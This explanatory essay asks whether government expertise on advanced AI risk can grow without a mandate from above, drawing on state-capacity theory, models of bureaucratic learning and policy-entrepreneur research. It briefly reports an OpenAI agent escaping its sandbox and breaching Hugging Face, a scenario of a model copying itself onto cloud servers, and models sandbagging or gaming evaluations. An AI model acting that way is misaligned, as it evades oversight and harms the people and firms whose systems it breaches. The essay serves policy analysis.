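# Can expertise on AI risk grow inside government without a mandate from the top?

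## What expertise, state capacity and mandate mean

Expertise on AI risk inside government is public officials' knowledge of how the most capable AI systems could cause severe harm. Some of it exists because political leaders ordered it, as with Britain's AI Security Institute, the best known of the government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Some of it grows without an order, as when an official in an energy or health department starts reading about the subject, gets good at it, and finds people in other agencies who have done the same. Whether this second route can give a state a real ability to deal with the risks is an open question. It is hard to discuss while "AI expertise in government" can mean anything from a senator's concern to a staffed laboratory.

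Advanced AI risk is the danger of severe harm from the most capable AI systems, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Officials find this risk hard to judge, partly because scientists do too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, note that developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do. Tests before release are a poor guide, since a model can reach the right answers by a shortcut, or perform worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers also know things that officials do not, such as what data they trained on and how their unreleased systems perform. In the worst case, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.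 Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice officials face between acting early, which may entrench rules that do not work, and waiting for proof, which may leave the public exposed.

### From awareness to capacity

Among the things people call expertise, awareness is the easiest to acquire. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that 26 members of the US House of Representatives had founded an AI safety caucus by November. Their press release cited the breach as a reason for Congress to understand the risks better, and they plan to bring in outside experts. These members have awareness, because they know that the danger exists and that they need help with it.

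Expertise starts when a person can judge a claim about a risk without relying on whoever made it. Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored below the company's own danger threshold on a test of biological weapons knowledge. An official who knows only that such a threshold matters would be relieved, while an expert would ask whether the test was multiple-choice, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether the model behaved as though it recognised a test.

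It is less clear how much technical skill this takes. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which lets a person do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which lets a person talk credibly with those who do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI regulators rely on interactional expertise, and that it becomes inadequate as systems become more opaque. In an ordinary science, outsiders can watch specialists cross-examine one another and infer what is settled. A frontier model has no such community of peers, and its track record comes largely from evaluations that it can learn to game. If that is right, officials need more and more expertise, and one who knew enough two years ago may not know enough today.

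An office's shared expertise is what it can still do after the only person who understands model testing resigns. Employing several experts does not by itself create shared expertise. Wenger (1998), in *Communities of practice*, argued that groups of colleagues retain tacit knowledge that a manual or database cannot capture, and that newcomers pick it up by taking part. Wenger's communities of practice are groups that share a field of work and learn it together through regular contact.

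State capacity is something else again: a government's ability to act on what it knows, which takes people, information, authority and money. The political scientists Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, define it as the strength of the causal link between a policy *p* that a government adopts and the outcome *y* that it wants. Three resources strengthen the link: revenue, human capital (the skill of the administration) and information. They propose multiplying the three, as economists do with labour and capital in a production function. In the simplest version,

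capacity = revenue × human capital × information,

so a zero anywhere gives zero overall, and extra money cannot make up for missing knowledge. Their account begins with a government that has already chosen its policy. Officials below the top cannot begin there, so for them authority belongs in the product as a fourth factor.

Capacity also varies within a single state. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, cites research that scored more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies separately, because a national average would hide the country's "islands of excellence". The components of capacity can also work against each other. Across countries, *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) links higher human capital to more AI talent, but links stronger digital administration to a lower chance of any publicly visible AI incident. That could mean fewer failures or better-hidden ones, though the paper interprets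 the link as one about visibility. The estimate is only about twice its standard error, so it is at most weak evidence that a well-run state may fail to see its problems.

### Two imagined governments

A government could employ ten people skilled enough to work in any AI laboratory, but give them no access to unreleased models, no right to ask a company for anything, and no place in the meetings where ministers decide. Another government could have an office with the power to demand documents and order a company to switch a system off, but nobody in it who understands AI.

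*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. If both governments faced this, the ten experts would hear rumours of it, understand them sooner than anyone else in the capital, and write an excellent memo, but nobody would have a duty to read it. In the other capital, the developer's notice would reach the right desk within the hour, and the office would have the power to make a cloud company shut machines down. But the office would not know which machines to shut down, whether the developer's account was complete, or whether the danger had passed when the developer announced that it had.

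Lindvall and Teorell illustrate this with an image from the sociologist Michael Mann, in which the Red Queen in *Alice in Wonderland* can order a beheading but needs a different kind of power to hunt Alice down. The office without experts has only the first kind. Both governments end up with a capacity near zero, as the multiplication predicts, but the one that lacks legal powers can be fixed sooner, because a frightened legislature can grant them in weeks, while skill takes years to accumulate. That is much of the reason to care about officials who learn before anyone tells them to. A government might instead borrow experts when it needs them, and Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, suggests preparing emergency teams of specialists whom agencies could take in at short notice.

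An office without experts is a realistic possibility. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that an office set up to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, four years after it got the job. The American centre that assesses new AI models has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

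### Capacity as the bottleneck in a crisis

Legislators have recently required companies to report serious AI incidents. California's rule has applied since January 2026 and the European Union's since August 2026; New York's starts in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues observe that each law relies on a recipient who can work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage. None of the laws specifies the recipient's side of the arrangement. More AI rules, whether private or public, therefore demand more of the state, and Mengesha and colleagues treat state capacity as the bottleneck. The commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, 2026) makes a similar case for rebuilding the US government's expertise.

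Their method tries to identify what a capable recipient would need. They list 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target (such as "contain" and "deployment"), and assess them against 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks with AI, or cyber attacks with AI. For each combination, a rater decides whether the capability meets a need in the scenario, whether a competent government could field it in time without preparation, and whether anything could replace it.

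The team assessed 13 of the 65 and found that 12 could not be improvised. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were also indispensable, so lacking any one of them would make the whole response fail, which is another form of Lindvall and Teorell's weakest link. Biological and cyber scenarios looked somewhat better because existing institutions could do part of the work.

These numbers deserve little weight. The researchers did the rating themselves, no capability got more than two ratings, and they consider the results tentative. They also assessed what governments need rather than what any actual government has, and assumed a generally competent government throughout. Their finding on coordination is more useful to officials without a mandate. Getting institutions to work together ranked near the top under almost every strategy the team tried, and the researchers recommend two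 inexpensive steps before any crisis: naming a lead institution for each type, and checking the existing networks of trust between agencies, laboratories and allies. But when they counted only the capabilities that would change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, and containing a deployed model in 32 percent.

### Judging the risks of AI and using AI at work

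An official who uses a chatbot all day may know nothing about what an unreleased model could do in hostile hands. Using AI and assessing its risks are different skills, though they share a vocabulary and often a budget. Vaintrob, who wants the US government to adopt AI faster, recommends that agencies build staff expertise through experiments with low-risk tools, training in AI literacy and channels for sharing knowledge. An official could do all of this, draft memos in half the time, and still be unable to judge a developer's safety report. Government programmes described as AI training often teach only these skills, so a large number of trained staff is not evidence of expertise in AI risk.

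Vaintrob would not separate using AI from overseeing it too sharply. Vaintrob argues that a government that does not use AI cannot keep up with the companies it oversees, and that gradual adoption gives agencies time to build their own experts. That seems partly right, since people who use models quickly learn that they fail in unexpected places. But a department can also adopt AI without staffing its oversight. By Vaintrob's figures, the Department of Defense accounts for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, yet it had filled only three of ten posts in its oversight office. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, separates the two jobs in a framework for public institutions. One layer covers tracking what frontier models can newly do, so that officials notice new kinds of harm. Another covers workflows, training and accountability when an agency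 installs a system.

### Mandate as a scale

A top-down mandate is a law, order or instruction from political or agency leaders that makes a task someone's duty. Sponsorship is weaker, because a senior official or office provides time, a host or a meeting room but creates no duty for anyone. There are at least five levels of support between a hostile manager and an act of parliament.

| Step | What the officials have | What they still lack |
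|---|---|---|
| No support | Their own evenings | Work time, and any right to raise the subject |
| Tolerated | A manager who knows and lets it continue | Any assurance about the next manager |
| Sponsored | Time, a host or a room from someone senior | A duty; if the work stops, nobody has failed at their job |
| Chartered | A written task from agency leaders | Protection when those leaders change |
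| Required by law | A statutory duty, usually with a budget | Skilled people, whom a statute cannot supply |

Wenger drew up a similar table for companies, running from groups that are invisible to the organisation, through "bootlegged" groups known only to a circle of insiders, to officially sanctioned ones. Its upper steps measure how much a group matters rather than how firmly anyone has ordered it. Wenger warned against reading any step as better than another, and the same caution applies to mandates. A task is institutionalised when it has a budget, posts and a formal duty and no longer depends on particular people. This usually requires one of the top two levels of mandate, but the Pentagon's empty posts show that a task can become formal well before there are people to do it.

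Real cases also fall between the steps. Staff at the American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That is pressure from the top without a charter. Senators Cantwell and Rounds wanted the top step itself when they urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

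"Grassroots" efforts usually sit on the tolerated or sponsored step. Officials with no support can read on their own, but they can hardly meet counterparts from other agencies in working hours. Wenger listed three typical problems for a bootlegged group: finding resources, having an impact and staying hidden. The last two conflict, because a group that has an impact gets noticed, and someone senior then either permits it or ends it. There is also a selection effect, because groups that leave a record tend to have had a host, as the US government's AI community of practice had in the General Services Administration. A group with a charter has a duty and no longer counts as grassroots. The success of a sponsored group is therefore evidence that officials can manage without an order, but not that they can manage without senior support.

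Discretion, an official's freedom to make or shape decisions using their own judgement, makes all of this possible. Fukuyama treats autonomy, the broader freedom of bureaucrats to set goals independently of politicians, as separate from capacity, and points out that Max Weber's classic model of bureaucracy excludes it. Reformers tend to advise poorer countries to reduce officials' autonomy and richer ones to increase it. Fukuyama explains this by arguing that autonomy serves a state well when its officials are competent.

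### The optimistic argument

People who expect expertise to grow from below rely on five premises, whether or not they state them. Together, these premises support the conclusion that a state can gain a real ability to understand advanced AI risk without a mandate from the top.

1. **Officials learn unprompted.** Some officials acquire expertise in advanced AI risk although it is nobody's instruction. This is false if they learn only after an assignment, if they stop at awareness, or if what they learn is how to use the tools.
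2. **Some push the issue.** Some of them become policy entrepreneurs, people who spend time, reputation or money to win a policy change they were not charged with making. This is false if the well-informed keep quiet, or leave for other jobs first.
3. **They connect across agencies.** They form an informal network, in which officials of different agencies exchange information and help without a charter, a budget or authority over one another. This is false if contact stops at the agency's door, or if members swap news and never help one another judge anything.
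4. **The group lasts.** It survives the departure of its founders and a change of political leadership. This is false if it fades with them. It also fails if the group survives only because someone gives it a mandate, since the mandate would then be doing the work.
5. **Decisions change.** At least some government decisions come out differently because of what the group knew. This is false if the same decisions would have followed anyway, which makes it the hardest premise to check.

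The conclusion needs all five premises. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time. Because the first two premises use the word "some", one keen official is enough to make them true, but far from enough to give a state capacity. A single well-placed official can learn, push and change a decision without the whole chain or any network, but when that official moves on, the government has no more expertise than before.

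## Why officials learn about a risk nobody asked them to study

The first premise of the optimistic argument is that some officials develop expertise in advanced AI risk without being told to. This takes months of reading, and they have to keep reading because the subject keeps changing. Managers rarely complain when an official doesn't do this work, so the premise needs an explanation of why anyone would.

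In *Slackers and Zealots*, the political scientists Gailmard and Patty (2007) use a mathematical model of the civil service to explain why officials develop expertise. They assume that new officials do not know their policy area and will make the effort to learn it only if they expect to get something in return. An older theory instead treated expertise as something people bring with them, so a government only had to hire competent staff and keep politicians out of their way.

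### How the model works

The model has two players, a legislature and an official, and two periods, roughly the early and late parts of a career. Officials are either "zealots", who care about what policy achieves, or "slackers", who care only about pay. Each official knows their own type, but the legislature does not.

1. The legislature sets the official's discretion, a range of policies from −*D* to *D* within which the official may choose.
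2. The official decides whether to pay a cost *c* to learn the policy area.
3. Chance produces ω, which stands for everything else that affects how the policy turns out. An official who has learned sees ω before acting, and one who has not must guess.
4. The official chooses a policy *x*, and the outcome is *x* + ω.
5. The official decides whether to stay or to take a better-paid job outside. Those who want to stay succeed only with some probability, which represents job security.
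6. The legislature sets discretion for the second period, knowing who has learned, and the official (or a replacement) makes another decision.

Slackers never learn, because learning does not raise their pay, and they leave after the first period. Zealots may learn, because knowledge lets them bring the outcome closer to the one they want. But Gailmard and Patty assume that the burden of learning outweighs any benefit it could bring in a single period, so a zealot learns only with a reasonable prospect of staying to use the knowledge. The legislature cannot reward expertise with money, so it offers discretion instead, which only zealots value.

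In the model, either nobody learns and everybody leaves early, or zealots learn and stay, and their policies drift towards their preferences. Neither result has disinterested experts carrying out the legislature's wishes. If this is right, the officials who study AI risk unprompted will mostly be people who already hold strong views about it, and their superiors may notice. Once the official's preferences are far enough from the legislature's, the legislature grants no discretion, and then nobody has a reason to learn.

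### What learning is worth

Gailmard and Patty measure an official's loss by the distance between the outcome and the one the official wants. Squaring that distance changes their model but makes the gain from learning easier to derive.

Suppose the official wants the outcome *p*, and ω has a mean of zero and a variance of σ². An official who has not learned must pick one *x* for all cases, and the expected loss is

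E[(*x* + ω − *p*)²] = (*x* − *p*)² + 2(*x* − *p*)E[ω] + E[ω²] = (*x* − *p*)² + σ².

The middle term disappears because ω averages zero. An official who doesn't know ω does best by setting *x* = *p*, which still leaves an average loss of σ². An official who knows ω can set *x* = *p* − ω and lose nothing. Learning ω therefore reduces the average loss by σ², the variance of ω. If loss is plain distance, as in the original paper, the gain is the average absolute value of ω, which also grows as the subject becomes less predictable.

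That calculation assumes the official has enough discretion to act on the knowledge. Suppose an official wants an outcome of zero and faces an ω of either +10 or −10, with equal odds. The variance is 100, so learning ω gains them 100 if they have full discretion. If they can only choose a value from −4 to 4, they can offset only 4 of the 10, which leaves a loss of 36 instead of 100 and a gain of 64. With no discretion the gain is zero, because the official cannot act on what they learn.

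Advanced AI looks like a high-variance subject, since even developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do. But for the same reason, an official who studies it will not learn ω exactly. If study removes a quarter of the uncertainty, it is worth only a quarter as much as learning ω exactly.

The choice between squared and plain distance also matters more for AI than for, say, road maintenance, because much of the concern about AI is about rare disasters. Compare an unknown that is always +1 or −1 with one that is almost always zero but has a 1 percent chance each of +10 and −10. Under squared distance, the rare disaster is worth twice as much study (a variance of 2 against 1). Under plain distance, it is worth a fifth as much (an average size of 0.2 against 1). An official who weighs errors only in proportion to their size will therefore have good reason to study something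 other than the rare disaster.

In the model, the legislature deliberately gives officials discretion. This is not a mandate, because nobody orders the official to learn, but it is a reward from above, and few officials have had one for studying AI risk. In an early draft of the paper, *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2004) observed that discretion can also arise without a decision at the top. When a bureaucracy is too large for politicians to control, officials keep some discretion whether or not anyone intended it, and this gives them a reason to learn.

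Officials may have a good deal of room for judgement where AI is concerned. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) describes "AI-relevant" policies, in areas such as education, health and urban planning, that barely affect how AI develops but that officials would make better if they knew where it was heading. An official who plans hospital capacity or writes a school curriculum can use that judgement in work that nobody thinks of as AI policy.

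### A rule for one official

A cruder version of the model is enough to follow a single official's decision. It is a simplification that drops the legislature and the difference in pay, and counts only what the official can achieve after learning. The official learns if

value of a better decision × chance that the knowledge reaches a decision × chance of still being in post > cost of learning.

Suppose, as in the example above, that a better decision is worth 100, and that the effort of learning counts as 4 on the same scale. The official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that their knowledge will ever reach a decision, and a 50 percent chance of still being there when it could. The expected gain is 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, which exceeds 4, so the official learns. If the chance of staying falls to 30 percent, the gain is 3 and the official doesn't learn, even though nothing about AI has changed.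 The most effort the official would accept is ten times the chance of staying, so the break-even chance is 40 percent. This matches what Gailmard and Patty prove in the full model, where the most effort a zealot will put into learning rises with job security.

The rule captures how a low value for any one factor can outweigh high values for the others, because the factors multiply. Its units are arbitrary, and officials do not multiply probabilities before opening a technical report.

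It also suggests why many officials would stop at awareness. Suppose a few evenings of reading take 0.5 units of effort and remove a quarter of the uncertainty, while real expertise takes a further 3.5 units and removes the rest. With a 30 percent chance of staying, the official gains the equivalent of 0.75 units from the reading and does it. Further study is worth only 2.25, less than the effort it takes, so the official stops there. At 50 percent it is worth 3.75, and the official carries on. If learning takes little effort at first and much more later, one would expect a department full of people who know that AI is dangerous but cannot judge a claim about it.

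Whether an official's knowledge is likely to reach a decision depends partly on superiors. *Public Sector Personnel Economics* (Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) extends the model to an agency run by a political appointee. The more capacity the appointee builds to review civil servants' proposals, the less expertise the civil servants acquire. Well-designed pay and promotion rules reduce this effect but cannot remove it. So political leaders who become interested in a subject and start checking the work closely may discourage the people who would have learned it on their own.

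An official's reason to learn also depends on how many others care about the policy. In Gailmard and Patty's model, zealots still care about policy after leaving, so when they are common, each can take a better-paid job and trust a successor to handle the details. If nearly everyone is a zealot, nobody learns. So the only person in a department who worries about AI has more reason to study it than one of twenty would. This supports the claim that some officials will learn, but gives less support to the hope that their numbers will snowball.

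### Caring about the job

The cost of 4 varies from person to person, and it is lower for people who enjoy reading about dangerous technology in the evening. Researchers call the wish to do work that benefits the public "public service motivation", and Cameron and colleagues cite studies from 1967 onwards to support its prominent role in government. This motivation can affect both sides of the inequality, because it raises the value of a better decision and makes the hours of study feel less burdensome.

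There is reasonable evidence that officials have convictions about policy. Gailmard and Patty cite surveys by Joel Aberbach and Bert Rockman in which career officials were most conservative late in the Reagan administration. Even then, the officials were much more liberal and Democratic than Congress was when Gailmard and Patty were writing. They also cite qualitative research in which officials at least sometimes acted on their beliefs. They think it obvious that people who join an environmental or workplace safety agency differ from the general population in how much they care about those subjects.

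This is harder to apply to AI. Environmental agencies attract environmentalists, but almost nobody joined a health or energy department ten years ago out of concern about advanced AI. Those who care about it now must have become interested some other way, for example by worrying about pandemics and then reading what models can do in biology. General devotion to public service doesn't explain why an official would take up AI in particular, since a dedicated official already has an assigned job.

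### Skills that AI companies also want

Gailmard and Patty assume that expertise is worth most inside government, as detailed knowledge of an agency's records or procedures would be. Their results also hold under the weaker assumption that experts lose some of their value when they leave. Officials who leave lose the value of knowing which statute lets an agency demand test data, or whose objection can stop a rule, but they keep the value of knowing how to judge a safety test, because AI companies want people who can do that.

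Economists distinguish such general skills from specific ones because the incentives to learn them differ. Other employers won't pay for specific skills, so workers need some assurance before acquiring them. The labour market rewards general skills, so the employer's difficulty is keeping the people who have them. Cameron and colleagues model two kinds of agency. Only zealots have a reason to learn in an agency whose skills have no outside market, but if the skills are marketable, slackers learn them too and then leave.

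Their example comes from two bureaus of the US Treasury. The Office of Public Debt ran bond auctions, a skill few private employers need. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency employs bank examiners, who learn to assess risk as a bank manager would and take a demanding three-part exam in their first years. In 2011, 4.6 percent of staff at the debt office left government service, against 8.7 percent at the bank regulator. Departures from the regulator were concentrated among people with less than ten years' service, the period when private employers can tell from the exam who is good. The regulator also paid more to keep its experienced staff. Among those with 20 to 25 years' service, 38 percent earned more than $150,000, against 8 percent at the debt office. A comparison of two bureaus in one year cannot separate the effect of skills from the bureaus' other differences, but the pattern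 is the one the theory predicts.

Officials with AI expertise look much more like bank examiners than bond auctioneers, because private employers want their skills. As early as 2016, Brundage and Bryson described a very high premium for new computer science graduates, because universities could not keep up with the demand for AI talent. The leading AI companies now pay well above any federal grade.

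Suppose, in the simplified rule, that expertise is also worth 10 to an official who leaves, in salary and interesting work. The gain from learning is now 10 × the chance of staying plus 10 × the chance of leaving, which is always 10, so the official learns even with a 30 percent chance of staying. With these numbers, job security no longer affects the decision to learn, but it still affects how many of these experts the government keeps, which is three out of ten instead of, say, nine. The market therefore supports the first premise but weakens the fourth, that the group lasts. It also makes an official's unprompted interest in AI weak evidence of public spirit, since a slacker who wants a company job would read the same papers.

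In principle, zealots should be the officials who stay. Lecture slides on the model from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) describe a zealot as someone who cares about policy whether they work in government or outside it, and who needs discretion. Zealots have a reason to stay because a replacement would take over their decisions if they left. This reasoning fits bank regulation, where the regulator makes the rules. It fits AI less well, because an official worried about loss of control might reasonably think that a safety team at a developer has more influence over that risk than a memo-writer in a department does. The usual remedy is to pay experts more, and some AI security institutes have won exemptions from civil service pay scales to do so. But an official in an ordinary department who learned about the risk without being asked cannot arrange such an exemption.

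The knowledge also goes out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that regulators wrote their thresholds for identifying the most powerful models before reasoning models appeared, and that these thresholds would have missed some reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. An official who had mastered the old way of ranking models had to start learning again. Relearning the subject every year is harder to justify than learning it once, particularly for someone who may not be in the job next year.

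### Job protection in the United States

An official's chance of staying in post depends partly on the law, which has changed in the United States. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel policy, issued a rule letting agencies move "policy-influencing" career posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, a successor to the Schedule F that President Trump created in 2020. According to OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), agencies will still fill these posts on merit, but the holders will work at will and cannot appeal a dismissal. OPM received 40,500 comments on its proposal, and about 94 percent opposed it. The rule will eventually affect about 50,000 employees, according to an estimate in Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career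 federal employees* (2026).

On 3 June 2026, Trump signed an order making the first transfers into Schedule Policy/Career, covering about 8,000 people (McKenzie 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). Almost all of their posts are at grade GS-15, the top of the ordinary scale, or above (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*). The people transferred include epidemiologists and other scientists (Vergano 2026, *White House reclassifies federal epidemiologists and other scientists*).

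More transfers seem likely. In August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert (Heckman 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*), and agencies had begun advertising vacancies in the new category (Wagner 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*).

An October court ruling against the administration probably does not help these employees. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reported that Judge Jesse Furman had rejected the administration's argument that the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 usurps the President's constitutional power. But OPM relies on an exception in that act for policy-influencing posts, so upholding the act leaves the exception in place.

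The eight thousand officials are a small fraction of the federal workforce, but their knowledge is the most likely to reach a decision. Suppose a senior official has a 10 percent chance of influencing a decision on AI and a 90 percent chance of still being in post. Learning is worth 9 to this official, more than double the cost. A junior analyst who is just as secure but has a 2 percent chance of influence gains only 1.8, so does not learn. If reclassification cuts the senior official's chance of staying to 30 percent, that official does not learn either.

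Whether it has cut expectations that far is unknown. The administration argues that strong protection shelters bad performers. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* cites figures showing that only about two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and a quarter for serious underperformance. Gailmard and Patty's model does not address this problem, because its slackers leave voluntarily for better pay. They acknowledge that tenure takes away one way of motivating staff, but do not model that loss. If many slackers stay because the job is safe, making dismissal easier could raise average expertise, provided that managers dismissed the right people.

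That proviso is especially a problem for officials who study a risk unprompted. OPM wants agencies to be able to remove people who perform badly or obstruct the President's directives. An official who has concluded from private study that AI is more dangerous than the administration believes may not be sure whether a frank memo would count as obstruction. Whistleblowing also offers less protection than before, because complaints from these employees now go to the agency's own general counsel instead of an independent office (Defense One, 2026).

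Gailmard and Patty credit secure tenure with the growth of expert federal agencies, and trace that tenure to executive orders of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. OPM says the orders prevented political and pretextual dismissals but gave no one tenure, and that no federal employee could appeal a removal until veterans gained the right in 1944. If OPM is right, agencies built up a good deal of expertise before any official could contest a dismissal, which suggests that officials respond more to how long they expect to stay than to their formal rights. If so, the workforce cuts of 2025 could have discouraged learning even among people who lost no legal protection.

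### Finding out what officials know

This evidence is indirect. Gailmard and Patty offer a theory, and Cameron and colleagues add evidence on departures and salaries, but neither tested what officials know about AI. Asking officials how familiar they are with AI would not settle the question, since many would be rating their skill with chatbots rather than their knowledge of AI's risks.

A better survey would give officials in several departments the same safety report from an AI developer and ask what was missing from it, when they had learned to spot the omission, and whether the subject was part of their job at the time. If the model is roughly right, many officials would be aware of the risk but only a few would be experts. Many of those experts would be senior, and a fair number would already be talking to recruiters.

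## Policy entrepreneurs inside government

An official who can judge an AI developer's safety report may still keep quiet about it. The second premise of the optimistic argument is that some officials will instead become policy entrepreneurs and push for change. The idea of the policy entrepreneur owes most to the political scientist John Kingdon. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he spent four years interviewing people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy to learn why governments take up some subjects and ignore others.

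### Kingdon's windows

Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, often after a disaster or a bad statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, mostly long before anyone wants them. The political stream changes with elections, the public mood and turnover of personnel. Policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics meet. Kingdon called this a window, and it tends to close quickly because attention moves on or a sympathetic politician leaves. Policy entrepreneurs keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has just caught politicians' attention.

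Some invented numbers illustrate why it helps to have a proposal ready. Suppose that three conditions each have a one-in-four chance of holding in any given year: politicians see AI risk as pressing, someone has a workable proposal, and the politics favour action. If the conditions are independent, all three hold in one year out of 64. An official who always has a workable proposal ready raises that to one year in 16. In reality, a disaster tends to change both the perceived problem and the politics, which makes a ready proposal even more valuable.

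Kingdon found that elected politicians and senior appointees put subjects on the agenda. Career officials rarely did, but they had more influence over which options politicians considered. If that still holds, an official who understands AI risk is unlikely to make Congress care about it, but could shape what Congress does once it cares. The House caucus that formed after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face is the sort of political change such an official would be waiting for.

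### Who the entrepreneurs are

The political scientist Michael Mintrom emphasises organising over waiting. His *Policy Entrepreneurs and Dynamic Change* (2019) describes policy entrepreneurs as energetic people who work with others in and around government to promote new policies. In an earlier study of school choice in the American states (1997), he asked education experts whether anyone in their state was acting as an entrepreneur for the idea. Legislatures were more likely to consider and adopt school choice in states where someone was. This is better evidence than a single success story, though entrepreneurs may also be drawn to states where they already have a chance of success.

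*So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (2019), published by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, summarises advice that Mintrom has also written for would-be entrepreneurs. The strategies include framing the problem, building networks and coalitions, and leading by example, which means showing that an idea works on a small scale before asking others to adopt it. An official worried about AI could lead by example without new authority, for instance by writing a short checklist for reading developers' safety reports and testing it on the next one that reaches the agency.

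Most research on policy entrepreneurs consists of case studies. In *Wind(ow) of Change*, Frisch Aviram, Cohen and Beeri (2020) reviewed 229 articles published between 1984 and 2017 to see what they have in common. They coded each article for who the entrepreneurs were, where they worked and what they did, then tested statistically which characteristics went with which strategies. They identified 20 strategies and sorted them by stage of the policy process. More than two-thirds of the articles described entrepreneurs at the national or international level.

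*Policy entrepreneurship on the street-level* (Edri-Peer, Silveira and colleagues, 2023) reprints the main counts of articles on policy entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs worked in the public sector in 114 articles, about half of those with a recorded sector, compared with 21 for the non-profit sector and 15 for private firms. Individuals acted alone in 87 articles, groups acted in 68, and the other 74 described both. Environmental policy was the most common field, with 55 articles, while technology had only seven.

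So policy entrepreneurs inside government are not unusual. But "public sector" can mean a minister as well as an analyst. Researchers also tend to write about entrepreneurs after something has happened, so we cannot tell from the counts how many well-informed officials kept quiet, or how many pushed for change and failed. The second premise requires only that some officials push for change, and the review supports that.

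Edri-Peer and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of policy entrepreneurs among frontline staff, such as teachers, social workers and health workers. All 15 described entrepreneurs who built networks inside government, 13 described networks outside it, and about half described people taking serious personal risks. In 13 of the studies, the entrepreneurs wanted to help their clients or the public. Officials who study AI risk may find it harder to stay motivated, because they cannot meet the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened, as a social worker meets the people hurt by a bad policy.

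### Experts, whistleblowers and guerrillas

Suppose an official in a health department notices that no agency checks whether new AI models could help someone make a dangerous virus. A dutiful expert would answer accurately if a superior asked about it, while a policy entrepreneur would ask for a meeting, draft a proposal for testing, look for allies in other agencies, and try again the next year if the proposal was rejected.

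A whistleblower exposes wrongdoing or a hidden danger. If the department had run such a check and buried an alarming result, an official who disclosed it would be a whistleblower. US law protects federal employees who disclose lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, among other things. The law does little for someone who thinks the government should adopt a new policy, because nobody has broken a rule and the danger from a model that no one has built yet is hard to call specific.

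In *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006), the public administration scholar Rosemary O'Leary calls it "guerrilla government" when career officials work against their superiors' wishes, usually in secret. In one of her cases, four federal employees in Nevada worked behind their superiors' backs to get water for shrinking wetlands. In the health department, a guerrilla who was told to drop the testing proposal might quietly pass it to a senator's staff. According to Edri-Peer and colleagues, policy entrepreneurs differ from guerrillas in that they try to change policy openly.

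That line is easy to cross. The Nevada employees wanted a policy change as much as any entrepreneur does, and an official may start out openly, then work in secret after a refusal. Most frontline entrepreneurs seem not to cross it. According to Edri-Peer and colleagues, they prefer methods that fit their agency's routines and avoid anything that looks subversive.

### How bureau chiefs won room to act

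Some American officials have gained enough standing that politicians let them set policy. Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) studies how this happened in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture between 1862 and 1928, and why it largely did not in the Department of the Interior. All three worked under the same presidents and Congresses, so Carpenter looks for the explanation inside the departments.

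Carpenter finds policy entrepreneurs among middle-level officials, especially bureau chiefs. They stayed in post long enough to learn their subject, try out new programmes and build a reputation for doing something nobody else in government could do. They also formed ties with many groups outside government, such as professional associations, women's clubs, newspapers and businesses. Once a chief had the reputation and the allies, politicians found it easier to go along with the chief's plans than to block them. Neither was enough alone, since a respected expert without allies is easy to ignore, and support from a single group makes an official look like its agent.

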